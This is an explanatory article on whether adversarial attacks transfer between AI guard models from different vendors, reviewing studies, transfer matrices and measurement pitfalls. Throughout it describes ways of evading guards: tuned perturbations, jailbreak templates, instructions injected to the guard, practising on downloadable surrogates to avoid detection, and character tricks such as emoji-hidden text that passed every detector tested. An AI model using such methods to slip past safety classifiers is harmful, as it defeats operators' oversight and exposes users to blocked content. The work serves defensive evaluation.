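# Transfer of adversarial attacks across guard models from different vendors

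## What are guard models, and what is a transferred attack?

A guard model, or guard, is a classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe so that the operator of an AI system can block the unsafe ones. The protected model is the AI model whose inputs or outputs the guard screens, typically a chatbot or an agent. Operators add guards because the protected model's training does not make it refuse every harmful request. Meta, Google, IBM, Alibaba, Mistral AI and the Allen Institute for AI publish downloadable guards. Microsoft offers its Prompt Shields as an online service, and OpenAI offers both downloadable guards, called gpt-oss-safeguard, and an online moderation service. An operator can run guards from two vendors together so that one may catch what the other misses. How much the second guard helps against a deliberate attacker depends on transfer, which is when an input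 prepared to evade one vendor's guard also evades the other's.

### Where a guard sits

An input guard checks the user's prompt before the protected model receives it, and an output guard checks the reply before the user sees it. Blocking a prompt early saves the cost of running the protected model, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes (the work was done in partnership with NVIDIA, whose guards are among those compared). An output guard, however, can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. Another reason to wait for the reply, according to *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the model card for Meta's current guard, is that the protected model may answer an unsafe prompt safely, leaving nothing to censor. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the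 overall refusal rate more.

The operator decides what happens after a guard model gives its verdict. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open input guard, lists blocking, routing, logging, escalation and additional review as options. OpenAI can return moderation scores alongside a generated reply, but the scores don't stop the model from generating, and the application has to check them before showing the reply to anyone. Some output guards act while the reply is being generated. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as scoring each token (a word or a piece of one) and stopping generation once the estimated harm crosses a threshold.

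Suppose a bank runs Llama Guard 4 on its own servers and also uses OpenAI's moderation service. The bank's application sends each customer's question to both guards. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe", while the OpenAI service returns a set of scores, which the application compares with thresholds the bank has chosen. If either guard flags the question, the customer gets a stock refusal and the question never reaches the protected model. Otherwise, the protected model writes an answer, and the customer sees it only if both guards pass it too. An attacker therefore has to get past four checks, two of them on an answer that the attacker can influence but does not write.

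Under the either-flags rule, the system blocks a prompt if either guard flags it. Suppose each guard misses 20 of 100 harmful prompts. Together they miss 20 if they miss the same ones, about 4 if their misses are statistically independent, and none if their misses don't overlap. But the rule can increase false alarms. Two guards that each wrongly flag 5 of 100 harmless prompts will together block between 5 and 10. An operator could instead block only prompts that both guards flag, which would cut false alarms, but then an attacker would only have to evade one guard.

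### Three designs

Most guards are language models that a vendor has fine-tuned for classification. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), the original Llama Guard set the pattern of reading a list of hazard categories together with the content, then writing a verdict and naming any categories violated. Meta made the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 by pruning its general-purpose model Llama 4 Scout and training the pruned model on safety data covering text and images. It sorts violations into 14 categories, from violent crimes to code interpreter abuse.

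The other vendors vary this recipe. Google's *ShieldGemma* page still offers ShieldGemma 1, which is built on Google's Gemma 2 models, as the guard for text; ShieldGemma 2 labels images. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, is built on Mistral 7B, as *ExpGuard* (2026) notes, and judges whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, built Qwen3Guard, which reports a risk level as well as a category, on its own Qwen3. IBM has replaced Granite Guardian 3.3 with version 4.1. The newest of these guards is Shieldstral, which Mistral AI announced in *Introducing Shieldstral* on August 4, 2026. The operator writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, and the guard's score is the probability it gives to "yes" relative to "no".

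Other guards are small encoder classifiers, which read a passage and output a score for each label without writing any text. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 comes in a version with 86 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of Llama Guard 4, and ProtectAI publishes detectors of the same general type. These classifiers usually detect only attempts to manipulate a model, such as prompt injection (commands hidden in material that the model is supposed to treat as data), while other guards handle harmful subject matter. That division is becoming less strict. *GLiGuard* (2026) takes a line of encoders that began with picking out names in text and adapts it to general safety moderation.

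Hosted services run on the vendor's machines. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a free endpoint for text and images, and Mozilla.ai's documentation page *OpenAI Moderation* lists 13 harm categories, each with its own score. Microsoft offers Prompt Shields, which scan for user prompts that try to get round a model's instructions or safety training, and for hidden instructions in documents, emails or web pages. Older studies refer to the Azure AI Content Safety service, which Microsoft has since renamed Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane, according to a notice on its page *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* (2025). Whether a guard is hosted depends on who holds the weights, and reveals little about how the model is built. OpenAI's classifier is descended from GPT-4o, according to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation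 model* (2024), so it has a good deal in common with the downloadable language-model guards.

| Guard | Vendor | Underlying model | What it returns | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | Llama 4 Scout, pruned | safe or unsafe, with categories | downloadable |
| ShieldGemma 1 | Google | Gemma 2 | judgement against a supplied guideline | downloadable |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | Mistral 7B | three judgements on request and response | downloadable |
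| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Qwen3 | risk level and category | downloadable |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | IBM | Granite 4.1 8B | yes or no on a supplied criterion | downloadable |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Meta | small encoder | detection of prompt attacks | downloadable |
| omni-moderation | OpenAI | GPT-4o | score for each harm category | held by vendor |
| Prompt Shields | Microsoft | not public | whether an attack was detected | held by vendor |

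Research uses older versions than those listed above. Young (2025) compared ten guards, including Llama Guard 3 and Granite Guardian 3.2 and 3.3, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The distillation paper mentioned above still treats Llama Guard 3 as the current generation. Results on an older version are evidence about its successor only to the extent that the two behave alike.

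Guards from different vendors can also be built from related models. One of the guards in Young's set is NVIDIA's, and its full name begins with "Llama-3.1" because NVIDIA started from Meta's model. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a guard for AI agents, also called SingGuard-NSFA, that is built on Qwen3.5. Aegis-Guard's developers started from another guard, Llama Guard, and fine-tuned it. An operator who combines guards from two vendors may be combining closely related models, which is one reason to look at what a guard is built from before counting it as an independent check.

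### Kinds of attack

An evasion occurs when a guard labels harmful text or a harmful image safe even though its policy prohibits that content. Llama Guard 4 has a category for false information about how elections work, but OpenAI's 13 categories do not include one, so a false polling date that passes OpenAI's service is not an evasion. In the opposite attack, called an induced false alarm, somebody alters harmless content until a guard labels it unsafe, perhaps to get another person's message blocked.

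To see how the methods differ, suppose a film website has a guard that blocks only spoilers, and a user wants to post that the butler did it.

The user could write a program that repeatedly makes small changes to the sentence, such as swapping a word or appending a few meaningless characters, and keeps those that move the guard's score towards "safe". The result is a tuned perturbation, a change found by search against one particular guard. It may look like gibberish to a person, and it can depend on quirks that only that guard has. If the program searches over hundreds of spoilers at once and finds one fixed string that changes the verdict on most of them, the user has a universal attack and doesn't need to search again for the next film.

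A jailbreak template requires no search. The user recasts the ending as a bedtime story, and the same recasting works for any film. An injected instruction is a sentence in the post that tells the guard the text has already passed review. The attack succeeds if the guard treats this sentence as a command rather than as more text to classify. It differs from the hidden instructions that Prompt Shields look for, which target the protected model rather than the guard. Meta warns in the model card for Llama Guard 4 that the guard may be susceptible to adversarial and prompt injection attacks because it is a language model.

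Finally, the user might write the spoiler in Welsh and find that several guards miss it because their vendors trained them mostly on English. This is a common weakness, meaning a type of input that several guards miss independently, without anyone tuning an attack on one of them. In Meta's in-house tests of model outputs, Llama Guard 4 showed a gap between languages, catching 69% of unsafe content in English and 43% across seven other languages.

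A transferred attack is one prepared against a source guard that also succeeds on a different target guard. Researchers usually report a transfer rate, the share of attacks successful on the source guard that also succeed on the target guard. These rates need careful reading, because a guard that catches only 69% of unsafe English text under ordinary conditions will let some attacks through even if they weren't tuned against another guard. Guards differ a great deal in how accurately they flag unsafe content. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* reports Mistral's own comparison of average F1 on text benchmarks, a measure that combines how much unsafe content a guard catches with how often its flags are right. Shieldstral scored 84.9%, Llama Guard 4 69.1% and ShieldGemma 9B 54.7%. The comparison deserves some suspicion because Mistral was evaluating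 its own product and the guards follow different policies, but the gaps are large.

### What the attacker can see

The search in the film example needs feedback, and how much the attacker gets depends on their access to the guard. With white-box access, the attacker has the guard's weights, so they can calculate how each possible change to the input would shift the verdict and run the guard as often as their hardware allows. Anyone can get white-box access to any of the downloadable guards in the table.

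With query access, the attacker can only send inputs and see verdicts or scores. Scores are more useful because they show whether a change helped even when the verdict stays the same. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free and returns a score for each category, which is about as much as query access can provide. A guard inside a finished product reveals much less, because the user sees a refusal and may not be able to tell whether the guard or the protected model produced it.

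An attacker with no access can't see the guard's weights or use its verdicts to refine an attack. This happens when the guard sends its verdicts only to a log or a review queue, or when the attacker gets only one try.

Transfer matters because these levels apply to each guard separately. An attacker who cannot inspect the bank's hosted guard can still download an open one and practise on it as a surrogate, meaning a model that stands in for the closed target. This also lowers the risk of being caught. OpenAI's guide suggests that operators use moderation results to, among other things, intervene with accounts that submit flagged content, so thousands of failed attempts against a live service may get the attacker noticed and cut off. No one else sees the same attempts on a private copy of Llama Guard. If attacks transfer well, keeping a guard's weights secret protects it less than it seems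 to, and an input that gets past one guard in the stack may also get past a second. If they transfer badly, the attacker has to find one input that gets past both guards, with good information about only one of them.

### How transfer first came to notice

About a decade before the current generation of guard models, researchers working on image recognition found adversarial examples, which are pictures with a small, deliberate change that makes a classifier name the wrong object. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, trace the finding that such pictures also fool other classifiers to papers from 2014 and 2015. To repeat a version of it, they trained ten networks of identical design on the same set of small photographs, varying only the random starting point, and searched for a single perturbation that would push twenty images from one class into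 another. On networks left out of the search, the perturbation worked about as often as on those included, or slightly less often. These are easy conditions for transfer, but guards from different vendors don't share training data or, in most cases, an underlying model.

In 2023 Zou and colleagues applied the idea to chat models with an attack called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). GCG uses white-box access to open models to search for a suffix, a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. A suffix tuned on Vicuna, an open chat model, also had some success on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2, whose weights the researchers did not have. Later findings are mixed. Two groups reported in 2024 that image-based jailbreaks did not transfer between models that read both images and text. When Gupta and colleagues tuned text suffixes on two such models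 and tried them on fourteen others, success ranged from 0 to 100%.

Earlier results on image classifiers and chat models don't settle whether attacks transfer between guards. A guard outputs a single label or score, as an image classifier does, but most current guards are built like chat models. The 2023 suffixes had to make a chat model start writing a harmful answer, while a suffix aimed at a guard has to change a single verdict, and achieving the first doesn't guarantee the second. An attacker targeting a guarded chatbot needs one input that does both.

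## How is transfer between guards measured?

Researchers usually record their results in a transfer matrix, a grid with a row for each source guard and a column for each target guard. The diagonal cells give the success rate of the direct attack, where the source and target are the same guard. The other cells in each row give the same attacks' success rates against guards they were not tuned on.

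Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, built such a matrix for five types of classifier trained to read handwritten digits. They altered digits to fool each type in turn, then tested every altered digit on all five. The decision tree misread between 47% and 89% of the altered digits, depending on which classifier they were meant to fool, while the neural network misread between 0.8% and 38%. With differences this large between targets, attacks may pass easily from guard A to guard B but hardly ever from B to A, so testing one direction gives little information about the other.

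In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless images to cause false alarms in four guards that process images together with text. With white-box access to each guard, they succeeded 78 to 84% of the time. Rates like these belong on the diagonal, and don't show whether the same images would cause false alarms in another guard.

### What to divide by

Each cell is a fraction, and its size depends heavily on the denominator. The usual transfer rate, here called the all-attacks rate, divides by every attack that beat the source guard. Its weakness is that the target may have missed some of the texts even before they were altered. The caught-only rate excludes those texts and gives the share of the rest that get past the target once altered.

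Suppose 100 altered texts evade the source guard, and the researcher tries them on two target guards. Guard A, a poor classifier, had already missed 60 of the original texts, while Guard B had missed only 5.

| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Originals it missed | 60 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Caught originals that pass once altered | 4 of 40 | 38 of 95 |
| All-attacks rate | 64% | 43% |
| Caught-only rate | 10% | 40% |

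By the all-attacks rate, attacks transfer better to Guard A. By the caught-only rate they transfer four times as well to Guard B. A short formula connects the two. If m is the share of originals that the target misses and c is the caught-only rate, then

all-attacks rate = m + (1 − m) × c

as long as the alterations don't cause the target to start catching texts that it used to miss. For Guard A this gives 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.64. When m is large, the all-attacks rate is high whatever the attack does.

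An operator who wants to know how much harmful text will get past a second guard needs the all-attacks rate, since a threat does the same damage whether or not the guard would have missed the original wording. Someone who wants to know whether an attack tuned on one guard carries over to another needs the caught-only rate, because guard A would have let 60 texts through even without an attack.

Published work mixes these conventions. Papernot and colleagues define transfer by counting changed verdicts, but their matrix counts every altered digit that the target misread, including any it would have misread unaltered. The formula in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) uses only images that both classifiers classified correctly before the attack. However, it includes attacks that failed on the source, so the reported rate can be much lower if half the attacks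 fail there.

The choice matters less for digit classifiers, which read most unaltered digits correctly, than for guards, which differ much more. *CourtGuard* (2026) compares several guards on eight sets of jailbreak prompts labeled by human raters. On every set, ShieldGemma 9B had an F1 below 0.20 and WildGuard had one above 0.80. An attack that beats WildGuard therefore has a good chance of also passing ShieldGemma 9B, for reasons unrelated to WildGuard.

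### From toxicity classifiers to Llama Guard 2

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, measured transfer from toxicity classifiers to a vendor's guard. The classifiers were built on BERT and RoBERTa, two small encoder models, and the guard was Llama Guard 2, an eight-billion-parameter predecessor of Llama Guard 4. They took English text from Jigsaw, a collection of Wikipedia comments, and ToxiGen, a collection of GPT-3-generated statements about 13 minority groups. Half of the ToxiGen statements are toxic, usually by implication. They used each classifier's gradients to search for word substitutions that changed its verdict, then passed the successful texts to Llama Guard 2.

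| Text | Attacks tuned on | Transfer, toxic text | Transfer, all text | Llama Guard 2 accuracy, altered | Llama Guard 2 accuracy, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | BERT | 26.3% | 3.1% | 88.3% | 90.5% |
| Jigsaw | RoBERTa | 18.9% | 1.8% | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| ToxiGen | BERT | 42.2% | 14.6% | 60.6% | 68.5% |
| ToxiGen | RoBERTa | 30.8% | 8.3% | 63.6% | 68.5% |

Furniturewala and Zubiaga call the transfer negligible, at no more than 15%, but that figure covers all text and so combines evasions with induced false alarms. For toxic ToxiGen statements, where a changed verdict is always an evasion, the rate was between 31% and 42%, which is high enough to matter to someone running a second guard.

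The low transfer rate on Jigsaw mostly reflects how few toxic comments Llama Guard 2 flagged before any attack. It caught only about 6.5% of them in their original form, so an attack seldom had an "unsafe" verdict to overturn. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the low detection rate to policy, since the guard's hazard categories don't cover comments that are merely rude or offensive. The guard's 90.5% accuracy doesn't show that it can detect toxicity, because roughly one comment in ten was toxic and labelling every comment safe would have scored about the same.

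The 26.3% in the toxic column must be a caught-only rate rather than a share of all toxic comments, because the guard had caught only 6.5% of those comments and the attacks couldn't overturn more verdicts than that. The formula above then gives an all-attacks rate of roughly 95% for toxic comments, which is the 93.5% the guard had missed plus about a quarter of the 6.5% it had caught. One could therefore correctly report from the same experiment that 3%, 26% or 95% of the BERT-tuned attacks transferred, depending on the denominator.

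The denominator of the column for all text is less clear. Furniturewala and Zubiaga describe the rate as the fraction of successful attacks where Llama Guard 2 classified the original correctly and the altered version incorrectly. Taken literally, this definition divides by every successful attack, including those on texts the guard already misclassified. Dividing only by attacks on texts it originally classified correctly would raise the ToxiGen rates from 14.6% and 8.3% to about 21% and 12%.

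They also attacked Llama Guard 2 directly on ToxiGen, which fills in the diagonal cell, and succeeded on 1,609 of 2,000 texts, or 80%. This figure may not be comparable with the 15% for transferred attacks. At its usual accuracy of about 69%, the guard would have classified only about 1,380 of the 2,000 texts correctly before the attack, fewer than the number of successes. Either the researchers chose texts that it had classified correctly, or the 1,609 include texts that it had already misclassified. In the second case, the comparable figure for transferred attacks is the guard's total error rate on the altered texts, which was 39% for attacks tuned on BERT. Direct attack would still be about twice as effective.

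A low transfer rate is weak evidence that a guard is robust. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that a transferred attack can fail simply because the two models have different weaknesses. PixelDefend, a defence for image classifiers, kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation but less than 10% under stronger attack. Llama Guard 2 withstood most of the texts that the BERT and RoBERTa searches produced, but failed on four texts out of five when the search had access to Llama Guard 2's weights.

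### Dataset or architecture?

Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that transfer depends on the dataset and not on the architecture. Their numbers don't establish either part of that claim.

The evidence that the dataset affects transfer is that the transfer rate across all text was nearly five times as high on ToxiGen as on Jigsaw. Among toxic texts that Llama Guard 2 had caught, it was only about 1.6 times as high, for both source classifiers. Most of the fivefold gap seems to come from running a guard on comments that its policy doesn't prohibit, and the rest depends on the few dozen toxic Jigsaw comments that Llama Guard 2 caught.

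The study had only one target guard, so it can't show whether a target with a different architecture would have behaved differently. Attacks tuned on BERT transferred better than attacks tuned on RoBERTa on both datasets, by a factor of about 1.4 among caught toxic texts. On ToxiGen, with several thousand attacks from each source, the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The choice of source does seem to matter, but this isn't evidence about architecture, because RoBERTa has essentially the same design as BERT with a different training procedure. The search also used a BERT model to propose replacement words for both classifiers, which the researchers acknowledge may understate RoBERTa's vulnerability.

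A proper test of how design affects transfer would need to hold training constant and include several source and target guards of each design, all with policies that cover the same text. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that attacks on image classifiers could transfer poorly between two models of the same architecture when only one was trained to resist attacks. Transfer could be stronger between models of different architectures when both were trained this way. Researchers who compare guards by design alone could easily mistake an effect of training for an effect of architecture.

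### What else can look like transfer

The toxicity study shows why researchers should report the target's miss rate on the unmodified texts alongside every transfer rate. Without that miss rate, readers can't convert one form of the transfer rate into the other, and they can't tell whether an attack succeeded or the guard was already missing the unmodified texts.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) shows how safeguards that block almost nothing can make attacks appear to transfer. The study protected the chat model Vicuna-7B with seven safeguards, one guard model and six simpler filters and interventions. Alotaibi and Ahmed tuned 100 prompts against each safeguard and another 100 against the undefended chat model, then tested all 800 prompts against every target. Leaving out the guard model, which blocked 786 of the prompts, attacks succeeded about 72% of the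 time against the target they were tuned on and 70% against the others. These similar rates are weak evidence of transfer because two of the safeguards blocked no prompts, another blocked 7 and another 30. Alotaibi and Ahmed could see this because they had also tested the prompts with no safeguard, where 73.5% succeeded.

Another control is to swap the same number of words at random, or append random characters of the same length, and measure how often the target guard misses the altered text. This helps separate misses caused by a weakness the target shares with the source guard from misses that any garbled text would cause. If random changes get 12% of caught texts past the target and tuned changes get 15%, very little of the 15% is transfer.

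*Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that one attack on image classifiers may seem to transfer better than another only because it changes the image more. According to *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (2021), transfer rates can look high because the attack has produced images so unlike those the classifiers were trained on that most of them would misread the images anyway. Wang and colleagues therefore cut the permitted change to each pixel to a quarter of the usual limit in their main test. Matching the size of the changes is difficult even in careful studies. Papernot and colleagues made the average change about the same for most of their classifiers, but the changes that fooled their decision tree were roughly a tenth as large, so the decision tree's row in their results isn't comparable with the others.

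The guards also need matching policies and thresholds. Matching policies means testing only on content that every guard in the matrix prohibits, which would have ruled out most of Jigsaw. Thresholds matter for guards that return scores, because a cautious setting makes a guard look resistant to transfer but also causes more false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each adjustable safeguard to block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. This is sensible, but the match held only for that kind of text. On a different set of harmless prompts, one safeguard raised the share that went unanswered from 8% to 26%. Researchers should therefore report which harmless texts they used to set the thresholds.

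Finally, the altered text has to remain harmful. The attacker gains nothing if it passes both guards and the protected model then refuses it, but a transfer rate based only on guard verdicts doesn't count such refusals. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent Vicuna plain harmful requests, one of their filters blocked none of them, yet only 7% led to a harmful answer because Vicuna refused most of them itself. Tuned prompts raised the share to 74%. On Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily, the same kind of attack worked on only about 15% of requests.

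When the text is a public comment, there is no protected model to test, so researchers have to judge whether a person would still find the altered comment toxic. Furniturewala and Zubiaga kept only altered texts whose similarity to the original scored above 0.95, which discarded about half of the successful attacks on Jigsaw and four-fifths of those on ToxiGen. This filter is useful, but an automatic score can stay high when a small change reverses a sentence's meaning, so people still need to check some of the texts.

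Judging the protected model's answers introduces its own errors. Alotaibi and Ahmed's automatic grader gave inconsistent verdicts on whether an answer was harmful in 4.7% of repeated pairs. On a sample weighted towards difficult cases, a human annotator rated 494 of 618 answers harmful, while the automatic graders rated 402 harmful.

Few studies apply all of these controls, even in the older field of image recognition. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), Wang, Ge and colleagues reviewed hundreds of papers and found no standard framework for evaluating transferred attacks.

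### How many trials are enough?

If a study tries 100 attacks on a second guard and none transfers, the true transfer rate could still be close to 3%. If each attack had a 3% chance of working, all 100 would fail with probability 0.97^100, or about 5%. The study therefore rules out rates above roughly 3% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. As a rule of thumb, zero successes in n independent trials puts the upper limit at about 3/n. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no successes.

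A rate of 3% is worth worrying about because an attacker with 100 different attacks, each with an independent 3% chance of getting through, has about a 95% chance of at least one success.

The number of trials behind a rate is often smaller than the study's size suggests. A researcher might start with 500 harmful texts, get 200 of them past the source guard, and find that the target guard caught only 60 of those 200 in their original form. The caught-only rate then comes from 60 texts, and even zero successes would be consistent with a true rate of 5%. The 26.3% rate for toxic Jigsaw comments would fit 10 successes among 38 comments, which is about how many Llama Guard 2 would be expected to catch. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 42%. The corresponding ToxiGen rate was 42.2%, so the difference between the datasets might be mostly noise.

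Repeated attempts on the same request add less information than new requests, because some requests get through more easily than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their attack on the undefended chat model three times over the same 100 requests, and the correlation between pairs of runs averaged 0.62. By the standard correction for repeated measurements, those 300 attempts give about as much information as 134 independent ones. A universal attack is an extreme case, because trying one fixed string on 1,000 inputs measures that string very precisely but gives almost no information about how another string would do.

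Measured transfer also depends on which guards are tested. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) retested 12 attack methods on 18 image classifiers of four types. It found that earlier work had often overestimated transfer because it had mainly tested attacks on a single type, and the ranking of the methods changed too. A matrix made up only of guards derived from Meta's Llama models could overestimate transfer in the same way, even if the guards came from different vendors.

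## Do perturbations tuned against one guard evade another?

In the few experiments that have tested this, perturbations tuned against one guard usually did not transfer to another. Images tuned to set off one guard model set off other guards less than 4% of the time, and text tuned to evade a small classifier evaded Llama Guard 3 about a quarter of the time. This evidence is too limited to settle the question for someone stacking guards from two vendors. The image study measured false alarms, the text figure comes from 49 inputs, and no published study appears to have tuned text against each of Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard and tested it on the other two.

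### Four guards for images

Shi and colleagues, whose direct attacks on four multimodal guards are described earlier, also tested the images tuned on each guard against the other three.

The four guards were Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta fine-tuned from an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model; LLaVA-Guard; Qwen-Guard, which runs on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL; and ShieldVLM, which reasons about the image and text together before giving a verdict. LLaVA-Guard and Qwen-Guard come from the same developers, so the matrix covers only three developers.

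A guard of this kind contains a vision encoder, which converts an image into a list of numbers that the rest of the model uses. Shi and colleagues ran a set of unsafe images through the encoder, then searched for a small change to a harmless picture that would bring its numbers close to those of the unsafe images. The search also favoured changes that made the guard answer "unsafe" when given sample questions about the picture. The researchers let each colour value change by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. An attacker can't know what a user will ask about an image, so they tested each altered image with ten new requests that GPT-4o-mini had written for it.

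The altered images triggered false alarms on the guard they were tuned against between 75.6% (ShieldVLM) and 85.9% (Qwen-Guard) of the time, but on other guards only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. For example, images tuned against Llama Guard 3 Vision triggered false alarms on that guard 82.8% of the time, compared with 0.9% on LLaVA-Guard and 3.7% on Qwen-Guard.

The choice of denominator hardly matters here, although it greatly changed the toxicity results. These rates divide by all tests, including those that failed on the source guard. Dividing only by tests that succeeded on the source guard would raise the highest rate to 5% at most. The guards flagged unaltered images at most 0.4% of the time, partly because Shi and colleagues replaced any request that set off a guard when paired with the clean image. The lowest transfer rates are therefore close to the rates for unaltered images.

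The sample is smaller than the reported rates suggest. Shi and colleagues drew 100 images from each of two collections, and a rate of 0.9% can't be a share of 100 images, so it must count pairs of an image and a request. A 3.7% rate could then mean that 37 images each set off Qwen-Guard once, or that four images set it off almost regardless of the request. The second case would be more useful to an attacker, who could find and reuse those four images.

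Switching to a different guard weakened the perturbations much more than compressing or smoothing the image did. In a test with half the permitted change per pixel, JPEG compression lowered the success rate on Llama Guard 3 Vision only from 78% to 71%, and smoothing lowered it to 61%.

Shi and colleagues attribute the low transfer to the guards' different vision encoders. A change that moves an image closer to unsafe images in one encoder's representation may not do so in another's. This is plausible because the search worked directly on one encoder's output, but they didn't test it, for instance by comparing two guards that share an encoder. The matrix suggests that sharing a developer isn't enough for transfer, because LLaVA-Guard and Qwen-Guard, which share one, resisted images tuned against each other as well as those tuned against the other guards.

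The 3.7% figure does not set an upper limit on transfer, because Shi and colleagues wanted low transfer. They imagine an attacker who runs a competing service and wants to disrupt a rival's guard without setting off their own, so the search did not select for images that work on other guards. An attacker who wants transfer would normally tune on several surrogates at once. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) tuned images on three open encoders, which led GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, general-purpose models acting as moderators, to label some unsafe images safe.

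The attack also runs in the opposite direction from evasion. Making a harmless street scene look violent to an encoder may be easier or harder than hiding real violence, and the matrix gives no evidence either way. Under the either-flags rule, an attacker who wants a harmless photo blocked has to fool only one guard, so low transfer offers no protection and a second guard gives the attacker another target. Blocking only what both guards flag would stop nearly all of these false alarms, but it would make evasion easier.

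### Character-level changes to text

*Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison across vendors for text. All five authors list an affiliation with Lancaster University, and four also list Mindgard, an AI security vendor with a commercial interest in showing that other companies' guards fail. But the researchers notified those companies, beginning in February 2024, and published the guards' detection rates for unaltered prompts, so readers can check how much of the evasion comes from the attacks.

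They tested six detectors on 78 jailbreaks and 476 prompt injections. All six look for attempts to manipulate a model, so a miss here means a detector classified a manipulative prompt as harmless. Five have downloadable weights. The sixth, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, is a hosted service that returns only a verdict.

The simpler half of the study altered the characters in each prompt in twelve ways, such as replacing letters with lookalikes or inserting invisible characters. These alterations are fixed and need no search or feedback from any guard, so if several guards miss the altered prompts, that is a common weakness rather than transfer. The results still provide a baseline for judging the tuned attacks.

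| Detector | Vendor | Jailbreaks missed, unaltered | Jailbreaks missed, altered | Injections missed, unaltered | Injections missed, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | Microsoft | 10% | 60% | 41% | 72% |
| Prompt Guard | Meta | 0% | 73% | 0.2% | 70% |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | Vijil | 0% | 92% | 1% | 88% |
| ProtectAI v1 | ProtectAI | 1% | 51% | 62% | 77% |
| ProtectAI v2 | ProtectAI | not tested | not tested | 16% | 20% |
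| NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect | NVIDIA | 13% | 73% | not tested | not tested |

The columns for altered text show averages over the twelve techniques. The unaltered rates for injections are only roughly comparable with them, because they match whole numbers of prompts out of 650, which suggests they were calculated before Hackett and colleagues removed the jailbreaks from that set. Azure Prompt Shield missed 72% of altered injections, but it also missed about 41% of unaltered ones. By contrast, nearly all of Prompt Guard's 70% miss rate is due to the alterations.

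Averages also understate what an attacker can do, because attackers can choose the most effective technique. One technique, which hides text inside emoji, got every prompt past every detector, so combining all six would not have caught any of them. A second technique did the same for jailbreaks. A third drew only 3 flags in 390 verdicts (78 jailbreaks, five detectors), so at least 75 of the 78 jailbreaks evaded all five detectors. For these techniques, the joint evasion rate is close to 100%, and using detectors from more vendors adds almost no protection.

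Garbling a prompt at random is much less effective. When Hackett and colleagues deleted characters at random, the average miss rate for jailbreaks rose from 5% to 8%. This rough control suggests that the successful techniques exploit specific gaps in how the detectors process text.

ProtectAI v2 is the exception in the table. It missed 20% of altered injections on average, but more than 8 points of that came from the emoji technique. The other eleven techniques averaged about 13%, less than the 16% of injections it missed unaltered. Odd characters apparently made it more likely to flag some prompts. ProtectAI released v2 five months after v1, which missed 77% of the same altered injections, so two guards from one vendor can differ as much as guards from different vendors.

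The obvious defence against character tricks is text normalisation, which converts each message to a standard form before a guard reads it. A normaliser can delete invisible characters, turn decorative letters back into ordinary ones and replace lookalikes with the letters they imitate. It runs before all the guards, so one fix helps every guard. Hackett and colleagues didn't test normalisation, so their results give no estimate of how much evasion it would prevent.

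Normalisation will probably be incomplete. Some substitutions can't be reversed reliably, since a digit that stands for a letter in one message is just a digit in another. Persian and several Indian scripts legitimately use invisible characters, and removing accents changes the meaning of words in Vietnamese. The operator also has to send the normalised text to the protected model, or the guard will check a different message from the one the model receives. Hackett and colleagues attribute the success of these techniques to a similar mismatch, in which a protected model can often interpret altered text that the guard's training didn't cover.

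### Borrowing word rankings from another guard

In the other half of the study, Hackett and colleagues tuned perturbations using eight established methods that change words, mostly by substituting synonyms or introducing misspellings. Each method ranks the words in a prompt by how much they influence the guard's verdict. It then alters the highest-ranked words, checks the guard's response, and continues until the verdict changes or it has no changes left to try.

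Average success against the targeted detector varied widely. For injections it was 95% on ProtectAI v1, 68% on ProtectAI v2, 63% on Azure Prompt Shield, 15% on Vijil's detector and 3% on Meta's Prompt Guard. For jailbreaks it was 65% on NVIDIA's detector, 36% on Vijil's, 24% on ProtectAI v1 and 13% on both Azure Prompt Shield and Prompt Guard. Hackett and colleagues suggest that these methods work less well on jailbreaks because jailbreaks are longer and more complex, so changing a few words makes less difference.

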